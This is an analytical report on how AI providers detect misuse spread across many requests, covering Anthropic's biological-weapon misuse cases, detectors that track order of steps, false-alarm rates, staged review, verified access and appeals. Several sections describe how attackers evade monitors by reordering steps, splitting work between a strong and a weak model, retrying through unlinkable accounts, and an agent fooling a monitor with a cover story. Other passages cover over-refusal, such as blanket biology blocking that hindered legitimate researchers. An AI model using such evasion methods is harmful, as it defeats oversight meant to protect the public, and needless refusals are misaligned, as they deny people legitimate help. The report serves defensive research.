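Anthropic divides the risk into help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but is unsure how much the model might speed up people who already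 have expertise.

These judgements are compatible with the trial's results because they concern newer models, and the greatest worry is about experts with resources, whom Hong and colleagues did not test. Developers also treat a model as having a capability partly as a precaution. In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, the first product it classified as having "High" biological capability. This level means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help, and had chosen the level so that the stronger safeguards would apply.

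A company can reasonably turn on safeguards before it has proof, but outsiders shouldn't treat the label as a measure of how many more attackers would succeed.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform.

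| Who was involved | Period | What raised concern | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military links | Found in May 2026; activity resumed within days of the bans | A classifier blocked help with a grant application to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Whether the aim was a vaccine or treatment, or a weapon |
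| A researcher at a credible institution outside the US | Several weeks; found in May 2026 | Plans to study how a dangerous animal virus adapts to new hosts, from an account that hid its location | Whether the results would help detect natural threats or create new ones |
| A customer of a reseller whose account served more than a dozen others | About an hour, within days of heavy use of the account | Claude drafted a complete grant application for a state-linked laboratory | The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the knowledge could also help someone strengthen one |
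| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Not given; account banned in May 2026 | A system for designing molecules based on natural toxins | The stated aim was new medicines, but the system could also design harmful molecules |
| A researcher in a national programme | Not given, but long enough for quarterly reports; account banned in May 2026 | Redesigned toxins, and instructions to keep their identities vague in progress reports | The stated aims were largely medical |

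Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. According to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether the research in the first case was meant for a weapon, but found such work at a military institution concerning. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, went further and called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* also describes the cases as attempts to develop biological weapons. The published evidence doesn't establish either claim.

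A detector built around the five stages would have had trouble with these cases. Claude mostly helped with grant applications, study design, data analysis and writing, which look like planning regardless of what is happening in the laboratory. In the second case, file labels suggested that the group probably had physical samples, but such clues depend on what a user happens to upload.

Evidence about the account was often more informative than the stage. In the first case, the application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the third, the account's logins led to infrastructure shared with accounts Anthropic had already banned. Hiding a location is weaker evidence, because anyone in a region Anthropic doesn't serve has to do so, even for harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions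 and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Two of the cases also show how an inventory for each account can go wrong. In the third case, the inventory for the reseller's account would have combined the work of more than a dozen unrelated customers. In the first case, the platform used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's record would have lacked the steps that most deserved attention.

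### Capabilities instead of named pathogens

A simple biological filter could look for names from a list of dangerous pathogens. It would flag a lot of medical research and could miss a new threat that isn't on the list. It could also fail when a user leaves the names out or, like the researcher in the fifth case, asks Claude to leave them out.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing what a model can do rather than which pathogens it has information about. Biologists have spent decades working out which kinds of research could cause severe outbreaks through accident or misuse. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators can use this experience to help decide which capabilities to test first.

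The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) recommends turning the idea into a standard set of tests. It also calls for ways to check that safeguards work and to find highly sensitive biological data in models' training sets. The AISI in the title is the US AI Safety Institute, a separate body from Britain's AISI.

These proposals are for testing models, especially those trained on biological data, rather than monitoring users. A designer could still borrow the principle and define each step by the ability a user gains, whatever the organism. Such steps would cover new threats and vague descriptions better than a list of names. But they would also match the work of more legitimate researchers, and a language model would have to understand the science well enough to recognise them.

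### Topic classifiers and account review

Providers now combine filters on biological topics with reviews of the accounts behind the requests. A filter can act in seconds but usually can't tell why someone is asking. A reviewer can consider the user's institution, connections and earlier activity, but the model may already have answered by then.

In a risk report, Anthropic lists several layers of protection for models that might help produce known weapons. Classifiers check traffic in real time, and offline monitoring looks for misuse afterwards. The company also limits access, pays people who find ways past its safeguards, and has teams for threat intelligence and rapid response. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators review concerning activity, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts involved, and use the findings to improve the safeguards.

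The classifiers are meant mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so they let through most of the toxin research in the fourth and fifth cases. In the second case, they blocked high-risk work on the stronger models, and the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that this kept the uplift small, though it did not measure what the researcher could have done without Claude.

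Anthropic restricts more of biology in its newest models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain high-risk biological tasks. Anthropic now argues that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

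OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can refuse more readily, and over a wider range of dual-use subjects, when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. This is a simple form of stateful monitoring. It could work well for biology, where a question that is fine from most users may call for more caution when the user has already asked for something alarming. But a biologist flagged by mistake could lose help with much of their ordinary work.

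OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI reports testing it on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where a single message often doesn't reveal the danger. Those results don't show how well it would connect technical requests made over months of biological research.

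A provider can combine evidence in this way only if it keeps some of it. The platform in Anthropic's first case sent its users' requests through a service that retained no data. A classifier could still block an individual request there, but reviewers had much less evidence to reconstruct the rest of the project from.

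## How adaptive users break the assumed order

Some users in Anthropic's cases skipped or repeated stages, or did part of the work with another company's model. A detector can miss misuse like this if its designers assumed that steps arrive in one order, that every step passes through the monitored system, that experts have already listed the route a user will take, or that users never react to the detector. Honest users break these assumptions too, so an unexpected pattern is poor evidence of either guilt or innocence.

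### The steps come in one order

The phishing chain expects a user to find targets (R), build an imitation login page (P), host it (H) and write the message (M). Suppose an attacker asks for the same four things in reverse: M, H, P, R. In the earlier example, an attacker's next request was for the expected step with probability 0.7 and for each other step with probability 0.1, while a harmless user asked for each step with probability 0.25. The reversed sequence contains none of the expected transitions, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by

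(0.1 / 0.25)³ = 0.4³ = 0.064.

The expected order gave a factor of about 22. Both users obtained the same four steps, but their odds differ by a factor of 343.

Most other orders have a similar effect. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four steps, one contains all three expected transitions (a factor of 22), three contain two (3.1), nine contain one (0.45) and eleven contain none (0.064). The factor is below 1 in 20 of the 24 orders, so in those orders a user who obtains everything the attack requires looks safer than before.

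People have ordinary reasons to do steps out of order. Someone launching a newsletter might arrange hosting while a colleague is still choosing the recipients, and an agent system may work on several tasks at once.

Repeated attempts distort the result even more. In the example, another M is the expected step after M, so a user who asks for an email and then for five revisions multiplies his odds by 2.8⁵ ≈ 172. He looks almost eight times as suspicious as an attacker who follows the whole chain. An attacker who needs three tries to find his targets looks less suspicious, because each extra R counts as unexpected, and his factor falls from 22 to 3.5. Counting each step only the first time it appears would fix both problems.

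In ChainWatch, their proposed monitor for agents' tool calls, Narayan and colleagues give backward moves a small probability because attackers sometimes repeat earlier behaviour. But a small probability still pulls the model's stage labels towards the expected order, and some of ChainWatch's blocking rules depend on those labels.

A designer can keep the evidence from order without relying on it by mixing two models of an attacker. One follows the chain and the other ignores order, which in this example means choosing each step with probability 0.25, as harmless users do. If L is the factor from the first model and the two models get equal weight, the combined factor is

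½L + ½.

This gives a combined factor of about 11.5 for the expected order and 0.53 for the reversed one. Seeing the expected order strengthens the evidence, but its absence weakens it by at most a factor of two, because L can't be negative and the combined factor therefore can't fall below one half. If the ordered model had a weight of only 0.2, the factors would be 5.2 and 0.81.

The mixture has to cover the user's whole history. Averaging the two models' probabilities at each request instead would give factors of 6.9 and 0.34, and every further unexpected request would lower the odds again.

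A factor of 0.53 still makes the reversed-order attacker look slightly safer, because the mixture measures only order and ignores that he has all four steps. A step inventory can count the full set of R, M, P and H, which multiplies the odds by 3,125 under the invented rates used earlier to weight steps by rarity. If the designer treats the set and its order as independent evidence, the reversed order reduces that factor to about 1,660 under the mixture and to 200 under the strict chain.

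Another option is a partial order, which keeps only real dependencies. With the two dependencies from the earlier example, P ≺ H and R ≺ M, 6 of the 24 orders remain. An attacker who always obeys both rules but otherwise works in a random order produces each of these with probability 1/6, compared with 1/24 for a harmless user who works in a random order. Seeing one of these 6 orders therefore multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 4, much less than the chain's 22.

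Rules that assume a fixed order of steps suit agents better than chatbots, because chatbot users can ask about the steps in any order. Even an agent may skip a step, for example by hosting a page that was made elsewhere.

### Every step passes through the monitored system

An attacker may already know how to do part of the work, or may get it from a search engine, a colleague or another model. Honest users do the same. A company that already has a mailing list and a web host may ask only for a message and a web page.

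The steps a provider doesn't see may be the most revealing. Pramod and colleagues describe earlier work by Jones and colleagues (2024), who combined a strong, safety-trained model with a weak one. The strong model handled hard but harmless-looking subtasks, the weak one handled easy but malicious subtasks, and together they produced results that neither produced alone. The strong model's provider would see only ordinary work. In the phishing example, R and M multiply the odds by only 25, while adding A (preparing a malicious attachment) raises the multiplier to 6,250.

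A partial-completion threshold allows for missing steps by flagging users before their inventory is complete. The table is based on the same invented rates and the assumption that harmless users obtain steps independently. Each inventory is scored against the closest minimal set in the tree.

| Threshold | Harmless users flagged | Steps an attacker could get elsewhere and still be flagged |
|---|---|---|
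| 100% | 0.004% | None |
| 75% | 0.17% | Any one of the four on the login-page route |
| Two-thirds | 1.1% | Any one on either route |
| 50% | 3.9% | Any two on the login-page route, or one on the attachment route |

Allowing for one missing step on either route flags about 270 times as many harmless users. Even at 50%, an attacker who needs only one of the three steps in {R, M, A} would escape.

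Giving extra weight to steps that an attacker can't easily get done elsewhere would help detection. If only the strongest models can do a step, the attacker has to bring it to a company that provides one. This advantage fades as freely available models improve.

### The expert list contains the route taken

Isak and Dressman compare Magnet's expert list to signature-based detection, which recognises only known patterns. Pramod and colleagues argue more broadly that any written safety policy is incomplete, because nobody can list every harmful goal in advance. They conclude that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, since real attackers can try attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

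Even a simple route can be missing from the tree. For example, a phishing message might ask the recipient to reply with the information the attacker wants. The attacker then needs no page or attachment, so his attack is complete when he has R and M, but the existing tree scores {R, M} at two-thirds.

Adding this route reduces the whole tree to R AND M, because both existing minimal sets contain {R, M} and so are no longer minimal. At the invented rates, 1% of harmless users would complete the new tree, compared with 0.004% for the old one. The designer would do better to split M by what the message asks for and treat a request for confidential information as a separate step.

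Legitimate use also changes. A new tool may let people skip a task that once took several requests, or make a once-rare step common. Experts therefore need to update their estimates of how often harmless users take each step, along with the routes.

Monitors that infer goals depend less on a list. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, propose one for traffic in which the provider can't tell which requests came from the same user. They assume that the pieces of an attack can arrive in any order. TwinGate converts each request into two embeddings:

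- One comes from a model trained to place requests near each other if they serve the same goal, even when their subjects differ.
- The other comes from an unmodified model and measures ordinary similarity. It helps prevent TwinGate from treating harmless users with related interests as one attacker.

On goals that were absent from its training data, TwinGate detected more than 76% of the malicious ones with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

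That result doesn't guarantee success on every new kind of task. Sun and colleagues, in their study of attackers with unlinkable accounts, tested the published version of TwinGate on programming tasks and on harmless requests for the same operations. At the threshold chosen to limit false alarms, it blocked no attacks. At other thresholds, it let through enough of the matching harmless requests but blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary, unrelated traffic. The two papers share a first author, so a rival did not pick this unfavourable test.

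In the same study, the threshold for a different detector transferred badly to new kinds of tasks. This detector used a language model to judge each request together with a summary of related earlier ones. On tasks similar to those used to set the threshold, it denied 0.64% of the matching harmless requests. On 11 new families of tasks, with the same threshold, it stopped nearly all the attacks but denied 65% of the matching harmless requests.

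Experts can add routes as new cases appear, but someone must first notice an attack that the list missed. A provider could look for such attacks by running a monitor that infers goals alongside the inventory. If the monitor raises an alarm while the inventory is nearly empty, either the monitor is wrong or the list lacks a route, and an expert could find out which. Isak and Dressman suggest automating part of the work by having software propose new ways to break down an attack.

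### How the remedies compare

The examples of four phishing attackers show what each remedy can and can't fix. The first three numerical columns give the factor by which order alone multiplies the odds, and the last column gives the inventory's score against the original tree.

| What the provider sees | Fixed chain | Equal mixture | Partial order | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, P, H, M | 22 | 11.5 | 4 | 100% |
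| M, H, P, R | 0.064 | 0.53 | 0 | 100% |
| R, P, M, with hosting from elsewhere | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 75% |
| R, M, for the unlisted reply route | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 | 67% |

The zero is the most dangerous entry, because it means a strict partial order treats the second attacker's sequence of steps as impossible even though he has obtained everything he needs. A designer who uses a strict partial order should mix it with an order-free model, as with the chain. This would change the 4 to 2.5 and the 0 to 0.5.

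Of the four, only the inventory gives the first two attackers the same score. Its drawback is that it ignores order even when order would help, such as when an agent moves directly from finding a weakness to exploiting it. For a chatbot, an inventory seems the best choice, perhaps with a small contribution from a mixture. For an agent, rules about dependent actions should carry more weight because the tool outputs show whether each action succeeded.

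None of these methods resolves the last two cases. A lower threshold would flag both attackers, along with many harmless users who take the same steps. A revised list could include the fourth attacker's route, but only after someone had learned about it.

### Behaviour does not change in response to the detector

Researchers studying computer intrusions have long known about mimicry, in which an intruder does harm while making the behaviour a detector measures look normal. Feng and colleagues (2023) found that attackers could similarly get past stateful defences for machine-learning models by adjusting their queries to the defences' responses.

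When a monitor blocks a request, the user learns that this version didn't work. Honest users also reword requests, try again later or break a large task into smaller ones, often because the first answer was poor or the refusal was a mistake. Treating every retry as a sign of guilt would punish them.

Even without learning anything, an attacker benefits from extra attempts. If each attempt at a step has probability r of getting through, and he can make k independent attempts at each of n steps, his chance of obtaining all of them is

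[1 − (1 − r)ᵏ]ⁿ.

Suppose a monitor blocks half of all attempts at each of the four steps R, M, P and H. An attacker who gets one attempt per step completes all four about 6% of the time. This rises to 32% with two attempts per step and 88% with five. A test that allows only one attempt per step could therefore make a weak defence look strong.

Sun and colleagues found this pattern in tests that favoured the defender. They tested a classifier based on wording and an inventory of the operations users had received. With one attempt per operation, 8.75% of attacks got past the classifier and none got past the inventory. After a single retry, about 99% succeeded against each.

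The study also tested a standard learning program that received only the monitor's decisions to allow or block its requests. Across simulated settings, a fixed way of making requests had a median success rate of 47.2%, while the learning program reached 99.4%. The defender gets no comparable feedback, because blocking a request doesn't reveal whether the user was an attacker.

Understanding the requests better would not solve this by itself. Sun and colleagues calculated what an ideal detector could do if it knew exactly what each request provided but could deny only a small share of harmless requests. In the most favourable arrangement, harmless users kept recognisable accounts and attackers did not. The detector then stopped every attack when each operation allowed one attempt, but 37% of attacks succeeded with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

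These results apply when attackers can easily retry through accounts that the provider can't link. The learning test also relied on the assumption that the service was in the same clean state at the start of every attempt. A detector is less vulnerable if it keeps its evidence after a block and if each new attempt takes the user some effort or money. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable account linkage, limits on request rates and narrower permissions for tools, among other measures. These measures can all burden honest users, and they don't stop an attacker who needs only one attempt.

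### Which detectors researchers tested against adaptive users

Isak and Dressman state that Magnet assumes a "non-adaptive attacker" who keeps one account. They tested it with added harmless sessions and repeated messages, but these followed fixed patterns regardless of Magnet's decisions. Narayan and colleagues have not tested ChainWatch at all, and they assume that the attacker can't learn its thresholds. That assumption may hold at first if the monitor is secret, but an attacker can learn something from each call ChainWatch blocks.

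The other detectors proposed or evaluated in 2026 faced various kinds of adaptation:

| Detector | Test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| TwinGate | Simulated adaptive attacks, of which 18% succeeded | Its performance did not carry over to the later programming tasks |
| The cross-account monitor from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Two months of attacks by testers who could inspect the monitor | The reported gain in detection speed comes from an automated attack, not from these testers |
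| The buffer in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* | A model reworded suspicious sessions up to six times | The rewording targeted a different monitor |
| Two of the monitors from Pramod and colleagues | A model reworded recorded attacks up to five times, using the monitor's reasons for flagging them | The attacker could not change any actions |
| The detectors tested by Sun and colleagues | Retries, and learning from blocked requests | They read only requests, which removed evidence that some of the original designs use |

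Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' exercise is probably the closest to a real contest, because people tried to defeat the monitor over a long period and the researchers then improved it. Sun and colleagues tested a detector based on that monitor, which blocked no attacks under their limits on false alarms. But their version read only the requests, while the original also reads the agent's context, so the result doesn't show that the original would fail.

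The defender had a much easier task in the test by Pramod and colleagues, where rewording rarely hid an attack and attempts after the second didn't help the attacker. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench (Najt and colleagues, 2026), in which a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten trials, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In that benchmark, the agent is the attacker and can design its actions to fit a cover story. A human who directs an agent probably falls somewhere between the two in difficulty, since he can change what he asks for but doesn't write every action. Pramod and colleagues say they can't tell where from their recorded conversations.

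A more informative test would give people a goal and let them choose the order of their steps, bring material from elsewhere and retry after a block. Honest users doing similar work should take part under the same rules, because they will also retry and skip steps. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how a detector groups requests, what happens after a block, and how its results change when users can retry or open new accounts. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after each change to the detector, since the attackers would adapt to the new version.

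## False alarms and what to do with a flag

A provider that lowers a detector's threshold to catch attackers who skip steps will also flag more harmless users. Harmless users vastly outnumber attackers on a real service, so nearly all of a detector's flags can be mistakes even if it does well in tests. The provider has to decide how to check the flags and how to treat flagged users in the meantime.

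### Why good test results can mean mostly false alarms

Half the scenarios in Isak and Dressman's test were attacks. Magnet's recall of 75.0% and F1 of 84.0% in that test correspond to a precision of about 95% and a false-positive rate of about 3.6%.

The table is for a hypothetical service with one million users, 100 of them attackers. It combines Magnet's recall with the false-positive rate from the test and then with a much lower one. It is only an illustration and assumes that the test rates hold for real users.

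| | False-positive rate of 3.6% | False-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged | 75 | 75 |
| Harmless users flagged | About 36,000 | About 100 |
| Precision | About 0.2% | About 43% |

In general, if r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of users who are attackers,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When attackers are very rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. If the detector caught all 100 attackers but kept its false-positive rate of 3.6%, its precision would still be below 0.3%. For half of its flags to be correct while it catches 75% of attackers, it could flag only about one harmless user in 13,000.

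Magnet's test had about 168 harmless scenarios, far too few to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.01%. Even zero false alarms would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a provider would need to test the detector on about 30,000 harmless users without a false alarm. It could collect better evidence by running the detector on its own traffic without acting on the flags. The share of all users flagged would then be a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate, even before anyone checked the flagged cases.

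The false alarm rate also needs a time period. A detector that flags 0.01% of harmless users each month, a different group each month, will flag about 1,200 in a million over a year.

### Staged review

Reading 36,000 people's histories to find 75 attackers would be slow, expensive and intrusive. A provider can reduce the work by running a lightweight screen on all traffic, sending what it flags to a stronger model, and sending a person only the cases that the stronger model also flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the first two stages. According to Isak and Dressman, a lightweight model checks each new message in the context of the conversation and escalates suspicious ones to a heavier classifier.

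Suppose each stage passes on 90% of the attackers it sees. Suppose also that the screen flags 5% of harmless users, the stronger model keeps 2% of those, and the reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. With these invented rates, the same million users would produce:

| After this stage | Attackers | Harmless users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | 90 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Stronger model | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |
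| Human reviewer | 73 | About 50 | 59% |

The reviewers would see about 1,080 cases. At 15 minutes each, that is 270 hours of work.

The calculation is probably too optimistic, because the stages are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The harmless users the screen flags are the ones who look most like attackers, and a penetration tester can look like an intruder to both models. If the stronger model clears only 80% of the harmless users it receives, instead of 98%, the reviewers will get about 10,000 harmless cases and need about 2,500 hours to review them. The provider should therefore measure each stage on the cases the previous stage sends it.

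The stages can also miss the same attackers. A cover story that gets past one language model may well get past another, and a reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may agree with it. Giving the stages different evidence would help. For example, the reviewer could check who owns the system under attack as well as read the conversation. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of users whom the earlier stages cleared, since otherwise the provider will learn little about the attacks it is missing.

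A reviewer can start from the list of completed steps. If a detector reports that a user has found targets (R), written a message (M) and built a login page (P), the reviewer can remove any steps marked by mistake and then check whether the rest belong together. The case for phishing is much stronger if the message and the page imitate the same company and the targets work there than if the three steps came from unrelated projects.

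The list can also mislead reviewers because it contains only evidence against the user. They need to see some of the ordinary work around the flagged steps too.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider has options between ignoring a flag and banning the user. The right response depends on how strong the evidence is, how much harm could happen while the provider waits for more evidence, and how much a mistake would hurt a harmless user.

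| Response | Evidence needed | Harm from waiting | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | A few dual-use steps that could fit together | Low, because the user is still far from completing an attack | Less privacy |
| Narrower answer | A request about a dangerous or difficult step, with an unclear purpose | Moderate, because a full answer might help an attacker | A less useful answer |
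| Refusal | A clearly harmful request, or one that would complete an attack | High, because the provider can't take the answer back | One task blocked or delayed |
| Suspension | Several consistent signs, confirmed by a person | High, because the user is likely to continue | Loss of the account and the work that depends on it |
| Report to authorities | Specific evidence of a serious crime or threat | High, and the provider can't prevent the harm by itself | Possibly a criminal investigation |

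When an agent is moving through someone else's network, a temporary pause may be justified on weaker evidence than a ban would need, because the damage could be done before a review finishes.

A simple rule shows why the same flag can justify one response but not another. Let p be the probability that the user is an attacker, B the harm that a response would prevent if he is, and C the harm it would do if he isn't. The response does more good than harm on average if

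p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a refusal does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user and prevents 999 units of harm from an attacker. Refusing is then worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the user is an attacker, is above 0.1%. If suspension does 100 units of harm to a harmless user and prevents a further 900 from an attacker, p has to be above 10%. In the million-user example, p is about 0.2% for a user flagged by the first detector, which is enough for a refusal but not for a suspension, and about 43% for a user flagged by the second, which is enough for both.

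This rule works poorly for rare disasters, because nobody can measure B well and a large enough guess will justify blocking almost anyone. Anthropic came close to doing that when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would stop many legitimate users, but did it because misuse could be catastrophic. It kept C fairly low by sending blocked requests to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still got some help.

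In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer of these switches in biology. That would spare many harmless users, but Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the new version misses. Reported improvements can also come from a change in policy. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the company's newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now allows people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities.

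Suspending a user is harder to justify when the user's purpose is unclear. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off a group of biologists who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the company said it had erred on the side of caution because of the possible consequences. Suspending users in such a case is defensible when B is very large, although a hidden location alone would not justify it.

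Reports to authorities need the strongest evidence. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its 2026 misuse cases with authorities "where appropriate", but gives no threshold. It reports child abuse material much more routinely. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching files against known images. A step inventory can't provide evidence that conclusive, so a person should investigate before the provider names a user to the police.

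### Access for verified professionals

None of these responses solves the dual-use problem, because even a careful reviewer may not know why someone is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes detecting requests whose harmfulness depends on the user and using verified information about that user to decide whether to answer. Without that information, a provider will refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers.

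Refusals can cause harm. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia elmondja, hogyan kell biológiai fegyvert csinálni?* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Refusals may also bring little benefit if an attacker can use another model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a molecular biologist's question about processing clinical samples, while four open-weight models answered it. The biologist rated the best of those answers higher than Opus 5's answer. The comparison used one question and one judge, but it suggests that the refusal prevented very little uplift.

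Anthropic and OpenAI now offer fewer refusals to professionals who verify themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels, the highest of which is for testing critical infrastructure and involves a review with the US government. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, called Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers biology. In late 2026, the main requirements were:

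| Programme | Who can apply | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity and a description of their security work; organisations also attest to login protections |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Stronger security controls and proof of expertise, such as certifications or accreditation; in-house teams also confirm that someone with authority approves each test |
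| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | For individuals: an identity check, a paid plan, a hardware security key and an age of at least 18 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Their cybersecurity abilities, planned defensive work and any verification OpenAI asks for |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and controls against misuse by insiders |

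Anthropic has been slower to open its most capable models to biologists. By August 2026, it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. It has since announced a Life Sciences Verification Program with safeguards that permit more biological work.

These programmes favour people with established employers, and may turn down legitimate researchers because of where they live or whom they work for. An independent penetration tester can join Anthropic's lowest level or Daybreak Blue, but not the levels meant for offensive testing. An individual Blue account also doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's biology application is for organisations, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to apply. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Anthropic also considers whether a government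 could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because a user's affiliation proves very little about their purpose. Andrew Weber, the former US defence official who reviewed Anthropic's biology cases, told Volz that companies should restrict such capabilities to trusted researchers. But a state weapons programme can employ real scientists at real institutions, who would pass a basic identity check.

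Other attackers could steal a verified account, set up a front company or recruit an employee. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that verification won't prevent all misuse. The programmes try to limit the damage in several ways:

- OpenAI requires hardware keys for individual cyber accounts, which makes a stolen password much less useful.
- Anthropic's Defense Access began with API keys that expire within seven days, and the company plans to stop allowing API keys there from 15 December 2026.
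- Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 approved users per organisation.
- OpenAI's biology customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

A key that expires after seven days could have shortened the three weeks that the ShinyHunters affiliate had a victim's key, but it would not have stopped an intrusion that took three hours. Verified accounts therefore still need monitoring. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data and have people review automated flags, although it exempts some organisations from retention. The monitor should treat certain steps as less suspicious when the user is verified, but still check for work outside the stated purpose.

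### Appeals and corrections

Verification systems make mistakes too. In August 2026, several users complained in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they had lost their access. One user, who had had access for more than a month, wrote that support staff blamed a technical fault and told him to reapply, and that he was then found ineligible. The individual posts are unverified, but OpenAI confirms that it removed access from some accounts through its own error. It also says that its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. These users may have done nothing suspicious, yet they had no clear way to get a person to correct the result.

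Anthropic gives approved security professionals a more direct way to challenge a blocked request. In an email to a member of its cyber programme, Anthropic (2026) explains how to submit a suspected false positive and says its team will review the block and use the feedback to improve the safeguards. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* offers an appeal form to people whose accounts have been closed, but promises only that the company will reply as soon as it can.

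Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The table combines its recent figures with those in its *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for banned users that quotes Anthropic's data.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
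| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become better at correcting them, or banned a different mix of users. The totals include bans for reasons such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and they don't show how many flags led to a ban or how many of those a person reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't use them to calculate the precision of Anthropic's misuse detection.

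They don't show how many bans were wrong, either. The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of the total for that period, but most banned users never appealed. If their bans were wrong as often as the bans that were appealed, the number of wrong bans would be about 1.2 million. That estimate is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but a range from 42,000 to 1.2 million is too wide to be very useful. No AI Lockout argues that ordinary users often get only a form and no reply, while public pressure can sometimes make a company review a ban again.

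A fair appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision and enough explanation for the user to respond. But revealing exactly which steps triggered the flag could help an attacker avoid it next time. The provider could instead name the general concern, such as phishing, and ask the user for evidence of permission.

If the appeal succeeds, the provider also has to correct the step inventory. Magnet never removes a mark, so restoring the account without changing the record could cause the same false alarm in the user's next session. The reviewer should delete any wrong mark. If a mark is right but the work was authorised, the reviewer should record the permission and when it expires.

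The provider can use successful appeals to find steps that experts defined too broadly, but it shouldn't rely on appeals to measure errors. People under closer monitoring usually don't know about it and can't appeal, so their cases need random checks as well.
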